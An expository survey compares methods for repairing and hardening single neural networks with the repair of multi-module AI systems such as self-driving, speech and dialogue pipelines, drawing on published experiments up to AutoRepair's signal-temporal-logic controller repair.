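# Repairing whole AI systems and making them robust, compared with repairing single neural networks

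## What it means to repair a whole AI system

Repairing an AI system means changing it to stop known failures without breaking what it already does correctly. Most published repair methods change a single deep neural network, which is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers don't write the network's rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Developers therefore correct a network's mistakes by changing the weights, the layers or the examples, because there is no faulty line of code to fix.

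AI products often contain more than one network, along with a good deal of ordinary software. An AI system consists of several modules that do a task together, at least one of which is a trained model. A module is a part with its own inputs and outputs, such as a detector that finds pedestrians in a picture, a planner that chooses a route, or a few lines of code that average two numbers. A module is upstream of the modules that use its output and downstream of those whose output it uses.

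### How modules fit together

Modules can work in parallel. For example, a car may have a camera and a LiDAR (a laser scanner), each with its own neural network. *Towards ML-Integration and Training Patterns for AI-Enabled Systems* (Peldszus, Knopp et al., 2025) describes a student race car in which one network finds traffic cones in the camera images, another finds them in the laser scans, and a fusion step merges the results into a single map of the track.

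Modules can also work in sequence, as in dictation, where one network condenses the sound into a numerical description and a second turns that description into text. The second network doesn't receive the recording itself, so it has no access to any information the first one loses.

The third arrangement mixes networks with ordinary software. A chat assistant that books hotels may use a network to work out what the customer wants, while conventional code records the dates and applies fixed rules to choose the next question. The parts pass information back and forth over many turns, so misreading the first message can cause a wrong booking much later.

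Larger systems combine all of these. Peldszus and colleagues also found a program in which one detector marks objects of interest in a street scene and passes them to two classifiers, one for traffic lights and one for road signs, so any change to the detector affects both. They report 28 models in the perception and prediction software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese autonomous driving system.

Apollo is an extreme case, but systems with several models are common. For *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) examined 2,928 open-source projects that use machine learning and found that on average only 34% of a project's functions involved it. They then read the code of 26 applications closely. Of these, 23 contained more than one model, and half contained more than five. In the most common arrangement, used by 15 of the 23, the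 user or the program picks one of several interchangeable models for the same job, so these counts somewhat overstate how much the models depend on one another.

### Two definitions of repair

Repair starts from observed failures. Robustness enhancement has the wider aim of making a model or system work under more kinds of disturbed or unfamiliar input, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. For example, a developer repairs a network by collecting 200 photographs in which it mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign and retraining it until it reads them correctly. Adding artificial fog to the training pictures before the network is used in fog makes it more robust. The two overlap in practice, since retraining on disturbed copies of the failures does both.

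*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines single-network repair, following earlier work. Given a model M and a set of inputs on which M predicts wrongly, the repairer tries to produce a new model M′ that predicts correctly on those inputs, either by improving the data and retraining or by directly correcting badly trained layers or neurons.

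You and colleagues define several neighbouring properties separately, each as a probability over future inputs:

- Correctness is the probability that M predicts the true label.
- Robustness is the probability that M still predicts the true label after someone adds a disturbance Δ to the input, where the size of Δ stays below a limit ε.
- Backward compatibility concerns regressions, which are cases that M handled correctly and M′ gets wrong. The measure is the probability that M′ fails given that M succeeded, so a low value is good.

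The definition of repair covers only the inputs that M got wrong. A model M′ that corrected all of them but got a thousand others wrong would still meet the definition, so You and colleagues also measure the other properties.

For a whole system, a graph G replaces the model M. Its nodes are the modules, and its arrows show which module's output goes to which other module. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes systems this way, as components with directed dependencies that can branch but cannot form a cycle. Many systems, however, form a cycle through the outside world, which engineers call a closed loop. For example, a car's steering affects what its camera sees next.

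A system-level requirement R replaces the true label. R is a condition on what the whole system does, such as keeping two seconds behind the vehicle in front. Runs, which are whole stretches of operation, replace single inputs. The repairer has some failing runs that break R and some passing runs that meet it. The repairer may change any node or arrow of G, for example by retraining a network, rewriting a piece of code, moving a threshold, replacing an average with a vote, or adding a connection that gives a late module the raw input. The repair succeeds if the changed system G′ meets R when it is run again in the situations that led to the failing runs, and still meets R in those that led to the passing runs.

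With a single module and the requirement "predict the true label", this definition is nearly the same as the one for a single network, except that it also explicitly requires the repair to preserve what worked. The difference grows with the number of modules. For a single network, each failure comes with the answer the network should have given, but a requirement on the whole system does not specify what a module in the middle should have produced. For example, a car that stops too late has violated its requirement, but this alone does not show whether the detector should have detected the obstacle earlier or the planner should have braked harder given the information it had.

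Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) point out in *SETA* that testing the whole system can reveal a failure without locating it, while testing each module alone misses faults that arise only when modules interact. Someone repairing a system must therefore choose where to intervene before choosing how, and the definition leaves that choice open.

### Four systems under disturbance

The clearest early statement that research had neglected this wider problem came in December 2022. That same year, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how four open-source AI systems coped with disturbed inputs in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*. They were assessing risk and did not repair the systems. But they looked inside the systems as well as at the final output, and their measurements show why a repair that considers only one network may target the wrong part of the system.

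The first system, Rambo, came second in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Three separately trained networks each take two consecutive road images and predict a steering angle, and the system averages their predictions. The second, ByteTrack, follows people and objects through a video. A detector draws boxes around them, and a tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. The tracker is a neural network in one version and conventional software in the others. The third, SpeechBrain, turns speech into text with two modules in sequence. The last, ConvLab-2, is a dialogue system for tasks such as hotel booking. Its four modules interpret the user's sentence, update a record of what the user wants, choose a response and put it into words.

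Wang and colleagues disturbed the inputs with corruptions, which are common defects that occur outside the laboratory. They used five for each type of data. For images, these were noise, motion blur, snow, reduced contrast and coarse pixels. For audio, they were reverberation, changed speed, distortion, background noise and shifted pitch. For text, they were digits written as words, deleted letters, changed letters, swapped letters and common misspellings. Each corruption had three levels of severity. The team ran more than 700 experimental configurations, which took over 5,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

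The table shows one version of each system, with its results on clean data and under the corruption that hurt it most at the highest severity.

| System | Measure | Clean data | Most harmful corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | Steering-angle error (lower is better) | 0.045 | 0.170, reduced contrast |
| ByteTrack | Tracking accuracy (higher is better) | 0.765 | 0.283, reduced contrast |
| SpeechBrain | Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.035 | 0.981, changed speed |
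| ConvLab-2 | Share of tasks completed (higher is better) | 70.5% | 3.2%, swapped letters |

Severe corruption damages single networks too, so these losses are not very surprising. Rambo's results under blur are more instructive because they show that averaging three networks can become worse than using one of them alone. On clean data, the first network had the highest error of the three, at 0.065, and averaging their predictions gave an error of 0.045, lower than that of any single network. Under the strongest motion blur, the first network's error rose by only 60%, to 0.104, while the errors of the second and third rose by 331.5% and 281.3%. Averaging then gave an error of 0.143. One could repair this by retraining the second and third networks on blurred images, or by leaving all three as they are and changing the rule that combines them. Wang and colleagues suggest something like the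 latter, discarding the bad predictions instead of always averaging.

In their discussion, Wang and colleagues report that mild reverberation raised the word error rate for speech recognition in one version of SpeechBrain from 0.035 to 0.100, a 185.7% loss of performance. Word error rate is the number of words the system substituted, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said, so errors rose from about one per 29 words to one per ten. Wang and colleagues checked the mildly corrupted clips themselves and judged that the change did not affect human perception.

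This case is neither typical nor the worst. Mild background noise raised the same version's error by 842.9%, to 0.330. Across all versions and corruptions, the average increase at the mildest level was 60.8%, but that one background noise result accounts for more than two-thirds of the total, and the other nineteen average about 20%. Percentage increases also look large when the starting error is very low. The comparison between versions is more reliable, and it shows that accuracy on clean data was a poor guide to robustness. A second version, with the same type of first module but a different type of second one, made six times as many errors on the clean recordings (0.212 against 0.035), yet mild reverberation did not raise its error.

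### Which module gives warning

Wang and colleagues next asked whether two signals from inside a system could warn of a coming failure. The first measures how far an input lies from the training data, based on activity in the network's second-to-last layer. An input that lies far away is "out of distribution", and there is no particular reason to expect the network to be right about it. The second signal is uncertainty, which the team estimated by running each network ten times on the same input, randomly switching off a tenth of its units each time, and measuring how far the ten outputs strayed on average from the normal one. A smaller average deviation means lower uncertainty.

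For each SpeechBrain clip, the study compared the change in a module's uncertainty from the clean to the corrupted recording with the change in the final text's word error rate. It measured their agreement with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means both changes rank the clips in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. In the version with the higher error on clean recordings, τ across all fifteen combinations of corruption and severity was between −0.09 and 0.13 for the first module and between 0.27 and 0.63 for the second. The second module had the higher τ in all sixty comparisons across the four versions.

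A likely reason is that the second module produces the text on which the error rate is measured, so variation in its output is variation in the words themselves. The first module produces only an intermediate description of the sound. The second module can absorb some variation in that description without changing the words, but some small variations may cause it to make a mistake, so uncertainty about the description is a weak guide to errors in the text. Consistent with this, the first module's uncertainty did show a moderate link with the final error, with τ as high as 0.46, in the version where the uncertainty of the two modules rose and fell together most closely.

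Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause. They warn that their uncertainty measure may not represent a module that makes no prediction of its own, and they write that it remains unclear how the first module's output affected the second. A weak correlation does not rule out the first module as the cause, because that module could be damaging the sound description consistently and with low uncertainty, which the measure would not detect.

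The distance signal, by contrast, was generally better at detecting corruption in the first module, probably because that module receives the corrupted input directly. Even there, it predicted little about the final error, so someone who monitored only the first module would have seen that the input had changed but learned little about whether the transcript was wrong. The most unusual clips also differed between the two speech modules. When the team selected the 1% of clips furthest from each module's training data, the two selections shared at most 11.5% of their clips, or 3 out of 26.

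The system's connections mattered as well as its modules. In ByteTrack, the detector's uncertainty and the tracker's rose together to some extent when the tracker received only the detector's boxes. This relation usually disappeared in the version whose tracker also receives the images. Wang and colleagues suspect that the more complex data flow is the cause. If that is right, one added connection was enough to make the detector's uncertainty a poor guide to the tracker's.

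### Refusing the worst one per cent

In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues used the signals to reject the riskiest 1% of SpeechBrain's predictions and measured the error on the rest. They took both signals from the second module, based on the earlier correlations, and compared five ways of choosing what to reject. The best method was usually to rank the clips by uncertainty and by distance from the training data, and to reject those that ranked high on both.

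In one version, this improved performance by 37.9% when the recordings played at four-fifths of normal speed, the mildest speed change. At double speed, the most severe change, it improved performance by 0.65%. No other version improved by more than about 12% under any corruption.

The large figure depends on how the errors were spread, because the method helps most when failures are few and easy to spot. One per cent of that test set is 26 clips, so an improvement of 37.9% implies that those clips contained more than a third of all the word errors. That is possible because inserted words count as errors, and a transcript that runs on can contain many more inserted words than the speaker said. Uncertainty alone identified most of these clips and gave an improvement of 36%. At double speed, the word error rate was 1.159, which means there were more errors than words. These errors were spread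 throughout the clips, so rejecting 1% of them made little difference.

Rejection is also a weak form of improvement by either definition of repair, because the speaker of a rejected clip gets no transcript and the system would fail on the same clip again. Dictation software can ask the user to repeat a sentence, but a steering system that rejects its own prediction still has to steer. The experiment does support a narrower claim, that a small addition outside the networks, guided by information from the right module, can sometimes lower a system's error without retraining.

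### The claim that no study existed

In discussing these results, Wang and colleagues named robustness enhancement and software repair as possible remedies. They cited five such methods for single networks but wrote that "there is no study on the system-level robustness enhancement or repair", and they suggested both as opportunities for research.

Wang and colleagues made this claim as a remark in a discussion, without a systematic review of the literature to support it. The claim is broad, and some earlier work came close to contradicting it. Nushi and colleagues had asked people to simulate fixes to the parts of an image-captioning system and measured the effect on the captions, but they did not build the fixes. Other researchers had repaired the rules that settle conflicts between the driving features of an automated car, but those rules were written by hand. Both studies are consistent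 with the claim if it refers only to automatic repair of systems made of several neural networks, but the claim was already too strong when it was made if it refers to every system that contains AI.

The claim is in any case about 2022. Chowdhury and D'Souza made a partly similar claim in January 2026, when they wrote that the leading techniques for testing robustness had been designed for single networks and did not scale well to pipelines of several. But they were writing about testing, and repair had advanced since 2022, especially for systems in which several language-model agents pass work to each other. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (July 2026) sorts existing methods for such systems into three families in its related-work survey: those that change the structure of the workflow, those that improve the agents themselves, and those that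 supervise the system while it runs.

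## The case for repairing one network at a time

Repairing a single network is a better-defined job than repairing a whole system. Training already uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The data is labelled with those answers, the developer can read and change every weight, and other researchers can repeat the repair using public collections of labelled images. A developer can therefore compute a fix, test it on images not used to make it, and sometimes prove that it holds for a whole range of inputs.

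Repairing whole systems also depends on these methods. Suppose engineers investigate a car that stopped too late and conclude that its pedestrian detector was at fault. They then need to repair a single network, changing the detector without spoiling what it already does well. On this view, researchers should learn to repair one network reliably before they take on systems with dozens.

*ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes most existing methods as the same two steps. The first selects, from all the network's weights W, the weights W\* to change. The second looks for new values of W\* that minimize the loss J on D, the images that guide the repair. In retraining, W\* includes every weight, so there is nothing to locate and the choice of D matters most. Other methods change only some of the weights, and much of the work is in finding them.

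### Retraining on images that resemble the failures

A developer whose network fails in fog may have only a few hundred foggy photographs. Retraining on those alone would fit the network to these particular pictures and make it worse on others. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRepair*, get around the shortage by copying the look of the failures onto the original training images, which are plentiful and already have labels. The method works as follows:

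1. Sort the collected failures into five clusters of similar images.
2. Pick a reference image, giving those near the centre of a cluster a higher chance.
3. Redraw a training image in the visual style of the reference, a technique called style transfer. If the training image shows a dog and the reference is foggy, the result is a dog in fog, and its label is still "dog".
4. Add ordinary changes such as rotation and shifting, and blend several altered versions with the original.
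5. Retrain the network on the original image X and two altered versions of it, X₁ and X₂.

The retraining minimises J(φ(X), y) + λ·JS(φ(X), φ(X₁), φ(X₂)), where φ is the network and y the true label. The first term is the usual error on the original image, and the second, weighted by λ, measures how much the three predictions differ.

Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to the 10,000 test images, which gave 50,000 images per corruption. They used 1,000 of the images that a network got wrong to guide the repair and tested on the rest, so the unrepaired network scores zero. For the simplest of the three networks, DeepRepair raised the score to between 35% and 69%, depending on the corruption. The best competing method, AugMix, which blends ordinary image changes without style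 transfer, reached between 30% and 48%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

The advantage shrank on a more powerful network, WideResNet, where AugMix scored higher for at least eight of the 15 corruptions. Much of the benefit there seems to have come from varied retraining in general. The test was also flawed because the same photograph could guide the repair at one severity and appear in the test at another. A paper by You and colleagues lists DeepRepair among the methods whose evaluation mixed repair and test data in this way. The overlap probably matters less for DeepRepair than for its rivals, because style transfer copies the guiding image's look but not its content.

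### Changing the structure of a block

Most modern image networks are stacks of blocks, each containing a few layers. ArchRepair picks one block and changes both its weights and its internal design.

ArchRepair combines two signals to locate the block to repair. The first is how often each neuron is active on images that the network gets wrong, compared with images it gets right. This signal is accurate but needs many test images. The second is the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in a weight and can be calculated from a few failures. ArchRepair then treats the block as a small graph, in which the nodes hold intermediate results and the connections are operations that turn one result into the next. It searches for a new design by gradually adjusting the choice of operations together with the weights, so it doesn't have to train a separate network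 for every possible design.

Qi and colleagues report average improvements of 3.9% on clean images and 7.8% on corrupted ones. Their argument for repairing blocks in particular is weaker. In a preliminary experiment, they adjusted the weights of one neuron, one layer, one block or the whole of a network called ResNet-18, which started with 85.00% accuracy. Fixing a neuron raised accuracy to 85.18% and fixing a block raised it to 85.19%, a difference of one picture in 10,000. Fixing the whole network raised it to 85.73% but took about twice as long as fixing a block. On a larger network, ResNet-50, adjusting everything lowered accuracy from 85.17% to 84.80%. These results show that local repair saves time, but they provide little evidence on whether the block is the right unit to repair.

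*Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023) gives a further reason for caution about any method that searches over designs. Kim and colleagues collected faults that developers make when they set up a network, such as a learning rate that is too high or an unsuitable layer. They compared a dedicated repair tool and two advanced optimisation tools with random search, which tries settings at random within a time limit. Random search did about as well as the advanced tools and sometimes better, and it clearly outperformed the dedicated repair tool. None of the four methods did well on the larger and more complex models. Kim and colleagues did not test ArchRepair, but their result makes random search the obvious baseline for it.

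### Searching for better values of a few weights

Arachne, by Jeongju Sohn, Sungmin Kang and Shin Yoo, repairs a network without retraining it. It starts with some images that the network gets wrong and some that it gets right. For each weight, it calculates the gradient of the loss and the weight's effect on the output, then selects the weights that influence the wrong answers more than the right ones.

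Arachne then searches for new values. Yu and colleagues describe a version that uses particle swarm optimisation, in which a population of candidate settings moves towards the best ones found so far. The 2023 version, described by You and colleagues, uses differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Both versions run the network with each candidate's values and score how well it corrects failures while preserving correct answers. The best candidate becomes the patch.

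Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is more precise than retraining, which can change a network's behaviour in many places. But the search uses only the images it is given, so a setting that corrects 50 known failures may not correct a new one.

### Patches with a formal guarantee

However many images developers test, the network may still fail on one they did not try. A formal guarantee rules out such failures for a limited set of inputs. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) aims for a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image x₀ if it gives the same label to x₀ and to every possible image that differs from x₀ by at most r in each pixel.

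Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into flat-sided regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each region. A linear function on such a region reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners, so a repair that gives acceptable outputs at every corner also gives acceptable outputs everywhere in between. PRDNN, which Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur published in 2021, and REASSURE, which Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li published in 2022, use this property to obtain their guarantees.

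PRDNN meets these conditions by correcting a layer of the network. REASSURE adds a small patch network for the linear region that contains a failing input, along with a support network that confines the patch to that region, to the original network. It finds the patch's parameters by linear programming, a standard way of choosing the best values within linear limits.

Chi and colleagues point out that the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so the box around it has about 10²³⁶ corners, far too many to check.

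Their own method, PatchPro, avoids the corners. It leaves the original network N unchanged and trains a separate small network Pᵢ for each known failure. An indicator checks whether a new image x lies within distance r of a known image xᵢ. If it does, the repaired network F adds the output of the patch to the original output:

F(x) = N(x) + Pᵢ(x)

To train the patch, PatchPro uses a verification tool called DeepPoly. For each wrong label ℓ, DeepPoly calculates a linear upper limit on the amount by which the score of ℓ could exceed the score of the correct label ℓ₀ anywhere in the region:

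F(x)_ℓ − F(x)_ℓ₀ ≤ α·x + β

The largest value of the right-hand side is easy to find because it occurs when each pixel is at one end of its permitted range. If that value is below zero for every wrong label, no image in the region can receive a wrong label. PatchPro treats any amount above zero as a loss and adjusts the patch to remove it. If training stalls, it splits the region in two and continues on the halves, where the limits are tighter. It stops after a set number of rounds, and if any loss remains, the repaired network has no guarantee.

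Chi and colleagues report that PatchPro produced a proved repair in every case on several collections of high-dimensional images. The proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the known images. For images outside them, PatchPro chooses patches by a rule of thumb, which may help but comes with no proof. The limit r also has to be small, and heavy fog changes many pixels by more than that, so a car's detector could have a proved repair and still fail in fog.

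Adversarial training, a form of robustness enhancement, offers wider but weaker protection. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to cause a mistake. For each training image x with true label y, the procedure finds the alteration Δ, of size at most ε, that most increases the loss J(φ(x + Δ), y), where φ is the network. It then trains the network to give the altered images their true labels by choosing weights that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. A related method, SENSEI, uses a genetic algorithm to find the worst natural variations of each image and trains the network on them.

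### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

Most of these methods looked good in their inventors' experiments. You et al. carried out the first large comparison under uniform conditions, for a software engineering conference in April 2026. They searched leading conferences and journals and found 36 methods for correcting a network's wrong predictions. Of these, 11 change the whole model through its data or training, 11 change particular layers, and 14 change particular neurons.

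The researchers dropped one method because of its age and 19 because they were not open-source and could not be reproduced or adapted. That left 16 methods: six that work on the whole model, two on layers and eight on neurons. The 16 include DeepRepair, Arachne and REASSURE, but not ArchRepair or PRDNN. Losing more than half the methods at this stage weakens the claim that anyone can check a single-network repair.

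The team applied the 16 methods to five image classifiers, ranging from an 8-layer network that reads handwritten digits to a 249-layer network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object. They divided each collection of images into four parts for training, guiding the repair, choosing the best repaired version and final testing. They ran every method three times. The main measures were accuracy, the repair rate (the share of the original network's mistakes that the repaired network corrects) and regressions (the share of all test images that the original network got right and the repaired network gets wrong).

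| What the method changes | Average change in accuracy | Repair rate | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neurons | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Accuracy hardly moves because the repair rate is a percentage of the images the network got wrong, while regressions come from the much largerset it got right. If a network classifies 90% of images correctly, fixing 14.82% of its mistakes raises accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, and regressions can easily cancel that gain.

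The best single result comes from Apricot, a method that trains 20 copies of a network on different parts of the training data. It then moves the original network's weights towards the copies that classify a failing image correctly and away from those that don't. On handwritten digits, the original network misclassified 105 of 5,000 test images. The reported rates imply that Apricot corrected about 78 of these mistakes and introduced about 20 new ones, raising accuracy from 97.90% to 99.06%.

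You et al. counted 63 combinations of a method and a network in which the method could run without ruining the network. Only 11 of these corrected more than 5% of the network's mistakes without lowering its overall accuracy, and ten of those 11 used methods that change the whole model. Three methods never lowered accuracy on any network they ran on, but two of them achieved this by changing very little. One corrected no mistakes on four of the five networks, and the other worked on only one network, where it corrected 0.53% of the mistakes.

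In the comparison, REASSURE corrected between 4% and 7% of the mistakes on the two networks it could handle, despite its formal guarantee. The guarantee covers the regions around known failures, and most of the new images used in the test lie outside those regions. DeepRepair corrected 22.54% of the mistakes on the digits and less than 8% on every other network, far below its results on corrupted images. This is probably because ordinary mistakes have no common look, such as fog, for style transfer to copy.

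### Larger networks

You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better. The table gives the repair rates of Apricot, DeepRepair, Arachne and HUDD. HUDD groups failures by the network's internal activity and retrains the network on new images similar to the typical failures in each group.

| Network and task | Layers | Apricot | HUDD | DeepRepair | Arachne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
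| LeNet5, digits | 8 | 73.97% | 50.79% | 22.54% | 12.70% |
| FaceNet, faces | 11 | 20.41% | 9.42% | 7.15% | 1.92% |
| VGG16, ten kinds of object | 42 | 36.91% | 36.48% | 2.81% | 5.42% |
| ResNet18, the same, partly without colour | 69 | 2.62% | 28.64% | 0.13% | 4.29% |
| DenseNet121, 1,000 kinds of object | 249 | lost over 10% of accuracy | 0.68% | 4.86% | 0.34% |

The decline is clear between the two ends of the table but uneven in the middle. The task, the number of classes and the starting accuracy all change along with the number of layers, so the experiment cannot show that size alone causes the decline. It does show that good results on handwritten digits do not justify expecting good results elsewhere.

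FSGMix, a method that creates extra training images based on a few failures, had the highest repair rate on the largest network, at 12.96%. Its rates imply that it corrected about 920 of roughly 7,100 mistakes and introduced about 880 new ones, a net gain of about 40 images out of 25,000. Even this network is small by 2026 standards. You et al. leave transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work.

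### Side effects

A repair can also damage properties that accuracy does not measure. You et al. tested the robustness of repaired networks by attacking them with adversarial examples, and tested their fairness by comparing how they treated different groups, such as faces of people of different races. No repair method was among the best on every measure.

HUDD corrected many mistakes but made the network easier to attack in all five cases. INNER, which corrects misleading internal features, improved fairness more than any other method, by 34% on faces, but it reduced accuracy by 7.6% on the partly colourless objects and made attacks on digits 23% more successful. One of the layer methods worsened fairness on faces by 44%. Editable Training, which prepares a network in advance for later corrections, preserved robustness most reliably. It also corrected 36.49% of ResNet18's mistakes, but caused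 so many regressions that accuracy fell slightly.

Strong repairs tended to cause more regressions, as one would expect when all of a network's knowledge shares the same weights. They could also be slow. Apricot took nearly 14 hours on the digits and more than nine days on VGG16, while REASSURE finished the digits in 13 seconds. You et al. therefore advise developers to choose a method according to what they most need to protect. They recommend FSGMix and DeepRepair for large networks, and methods that change layers for tasks in which people have learned to rely on a model's behaviour, such as medical diagnosis, because these methods cause fewer regressions.

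They also tried to reduce the side effects by combining the predictions of the original and repaired networks, either by voting or by giving more weight to the less uncertain network. In their example, a face classifier repaired with Apricot, this reduced the damage to robustness, fairness and answers that were previously correct, while accuracy stayed relatively high. They regard this method as treating symptoms. It also departs from single-network repair, since two networks and a rule for combining them already form a small AI system.

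### Why industry has not adopted these methods

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from different fields about networks that change over time. The later comparison uses these interviews to give two reasons why companies do not use the repair methods. Practitioners doubt that the methods work, because their inventors tested them on different data and sometimes used test images in the repair. They also fear that a method aimed at correct predictions will reduce robustness or fairness, or break behaviour that was correct before.

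The comparison largely supports both concerns. A company with a working product has good reason to refuse a repair that corrects 900 answers and breaks almost as many, especially if its customers rely on the answers that break. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), a separate interview study of how practitioners test, debug and repair networks, also describes a gap between research and practice.

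These findings weaken the case for single-network repair even in its own setting, where the loss, labels and benchmarks are all available. But they don't show that working on whole systems would be easier. A whole-system method that ends by retraining one of the networks would face the same regressions, and these could cause problems in more modules.

### Why research gathered here

Wang and colleagues, whose corruption experiments exposed weaknesses in four complete systems, list several reasons such systems are hard to study. Companies treat most of their AI systems as intellectual property, and commercial and privacy restrictions often keep the training data out of reach. No general techniques existed for analysing a complex system as a whole. Measuring real-world performance requires new labelled data, which is slow and difficult to collect. Because of these limits, the team chose their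 four systems mainly for the availability of code and data, and used artificial corruptions instead of field recordings.

Wang and colleagues were explaining why few people analyse whole systems, not why repair research developed as it did. It is reasonable to infer that their reasons also apply to repair, because nobody can repair a system they cannot obtain.

Shared benchmarks probably steered people towards repairing single networks, but this inference is less certain, as no one seems to have asked them. You et al. document that the inventors of all 16 methods tested them on image classification, so a researcher with a new method can compare it with earlier ones on the same task. Someone who wants to repair a whole system must first choose a system, write down its requirement, collect failing runs and adapt the rival methods.

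Ignorance of the wider problem is a poor explanation for researchers' focus on single networks. Zhijie Wang and Lei Ma, who drew attention to the lack of system-level repair in 2022, had helped to write *ArchRepair* a year earlier, and Ma also worked on *DeepRepair*. Both had worked on single-network repair themselves and still considered it incomplete.

Automated driving is a useful check because a self-driving car is clearly more than a single network. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic map of research on debugging these systems, which it defines as locating, explaining and repairing faults. The study found that debugging had received far less attention than testing. Shaw and colleagues chose a broad map over a narrower review because there was so little research to examine. Earlier surveys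 covered the many ways of making a driving system fail in simulation, but not what engineers should do afterwards.

Shaw and colleagues describe the existing work as fragmented but promising. They distinguish two approaches to repair. One searches for replacement code, often with a genetic algorithm, and risks producing code that passes the available tests but fails in other situations. The other patches the neurons responsible for a wrong output, as Arachne does. Their map includes network repair only where researchers applied it to driving, so it leaves out general methods tested on photographs. It also omits corrections that a system makes while it runs, so it understates the total effort to keep faulty driving systems safe.

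The map also points to a technical reason for the focus on single networks. When an image classifier fails, engineers have one wrong answer to correct. In a simulated drive, each module may run thousands of times, so if the drive ends in a collision, engineers have thousands of outputs to check for the cause.

The labels that make single-network repair convenient don't distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. For a car, confusing a lorry with a bus matters much less than failing to recognise a pedestrian. Of the 16 methods, only DISTRREP accounts for this. It searches for a separate patch for each kind of mistake, then merges the patches according to how dangerous the mistakes are. To include it in their comparison, You and colleagues needed to know which classes mattered most. For the ten kinds of object, they followed DISTRREP's published code, which gives priority to vehicles, and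 they extended this approach to two other collections of images. They could not get these priorities from the labels, because how much a mistake matters depends on how the rest of the system uses the network's answer.

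## The case for repairing a network against the whole system's requirement

How much a network's mistake matters depends on the rest of the system, so some researchers repair a single network but judge the repair by how the whole system behaves. For example, if a car's cruise control follows other vehicles too closely, they would change only the network that sets the car's acceleration, and count the repair as a success if the car then stays far enough back.

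Most of this work concerns controllers, which turn the current state of a machine into commands. A controller rarely has only one right command at each moment. For example, a car can keep its distance by braking gently now or harder a second later. People therefore can't label a controller's outputs the way they label photographs, but a simulator can easily measure whether the car came too close.

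Zhijie Wang and Lei Ma also worked on *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023), which describes its method as the first to repair neural controllers against system-level safety requirements.

### Scoring a whole run

AutoRepair needs a precise way to state what the system should do. It uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. The basic statements are comparisons, such as "the gap is greater than 5". Engineers join these with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Lyu and colleagues illustrate the language with a requirement for cruise control:

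□[0,T] (d_rel > 5)

Here d_rel is the distance to the car ahead, and □[0,T] means "always, from the start of the run to time T".

The logic also gives each run a score, which measures how far the run is from breaking the requirement. Researchers call this score "robustness", although it has nothing to do with tolerance of noisy inputs. It follows a few rules:

- The comparison d_rel > 5 scores d_rel − 5.
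- "Not" reverses the sign of a score.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

A run with a positive score meets the requirement, and one with a negative score breaks it. The table shows an invented six-second run, with the gap in metres.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
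| Gap | 20 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Gap − 5 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The lowest number in the last row is −2, so the run scores −2. If the car had braked slightly earlier and its smallest gap had been 4.5 metres, the run would have scored −0.5. Both runs fail, but the higher score shows that earlier braking helps. A search program can use this difference to move towards a run that passes, which it couldn't do with only pass-or-fail results.

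The score has two weaknesses. It depends only on the worst moment, so a car that is 2 metres too close for an instant scores the same as one that is 2 metres too close for a minute. It also treats a unit of speed as equivalent to a unit of distance. The formula in the cruise-control experiments requires a gap of at least 10 and a speed of at most 30 throughout a 50-second run. A run with a smallest gap of 14 and a top speed of 29 has margins of 4 and 1, and its score is the lower of these, 1.

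### From a failed run to a retrained controller

AutoRepair works on systems that consist of a physical machine and a neural controller. In the cruise-control system, the controller sets the car's acceleration, and the acceleration of the car ahead is an input from outside. The method works as follows:

1. Run the system many times in simulation and record the inputs, states, commands and outputs.
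2. Score each run. If a run has a negative score, find the violating episode, which is the stretch where the system breaks the requirement. In the invented run, this is from second 4 to second 5.
3. Search for a patch, a short sequence of replacement commands that removes the violation with as little change as possible. The patch must start no later than the episode does, and it must end no later than the episode ends.
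4. Rerun the system with the same outside input. The original controller drives until the patch starts and takes over again when it ends. If the new run contains another violation, repair that too, and continue until the whole run passes.
5. Add the states and commands from the corrected run to the training data, and retrain the controller.

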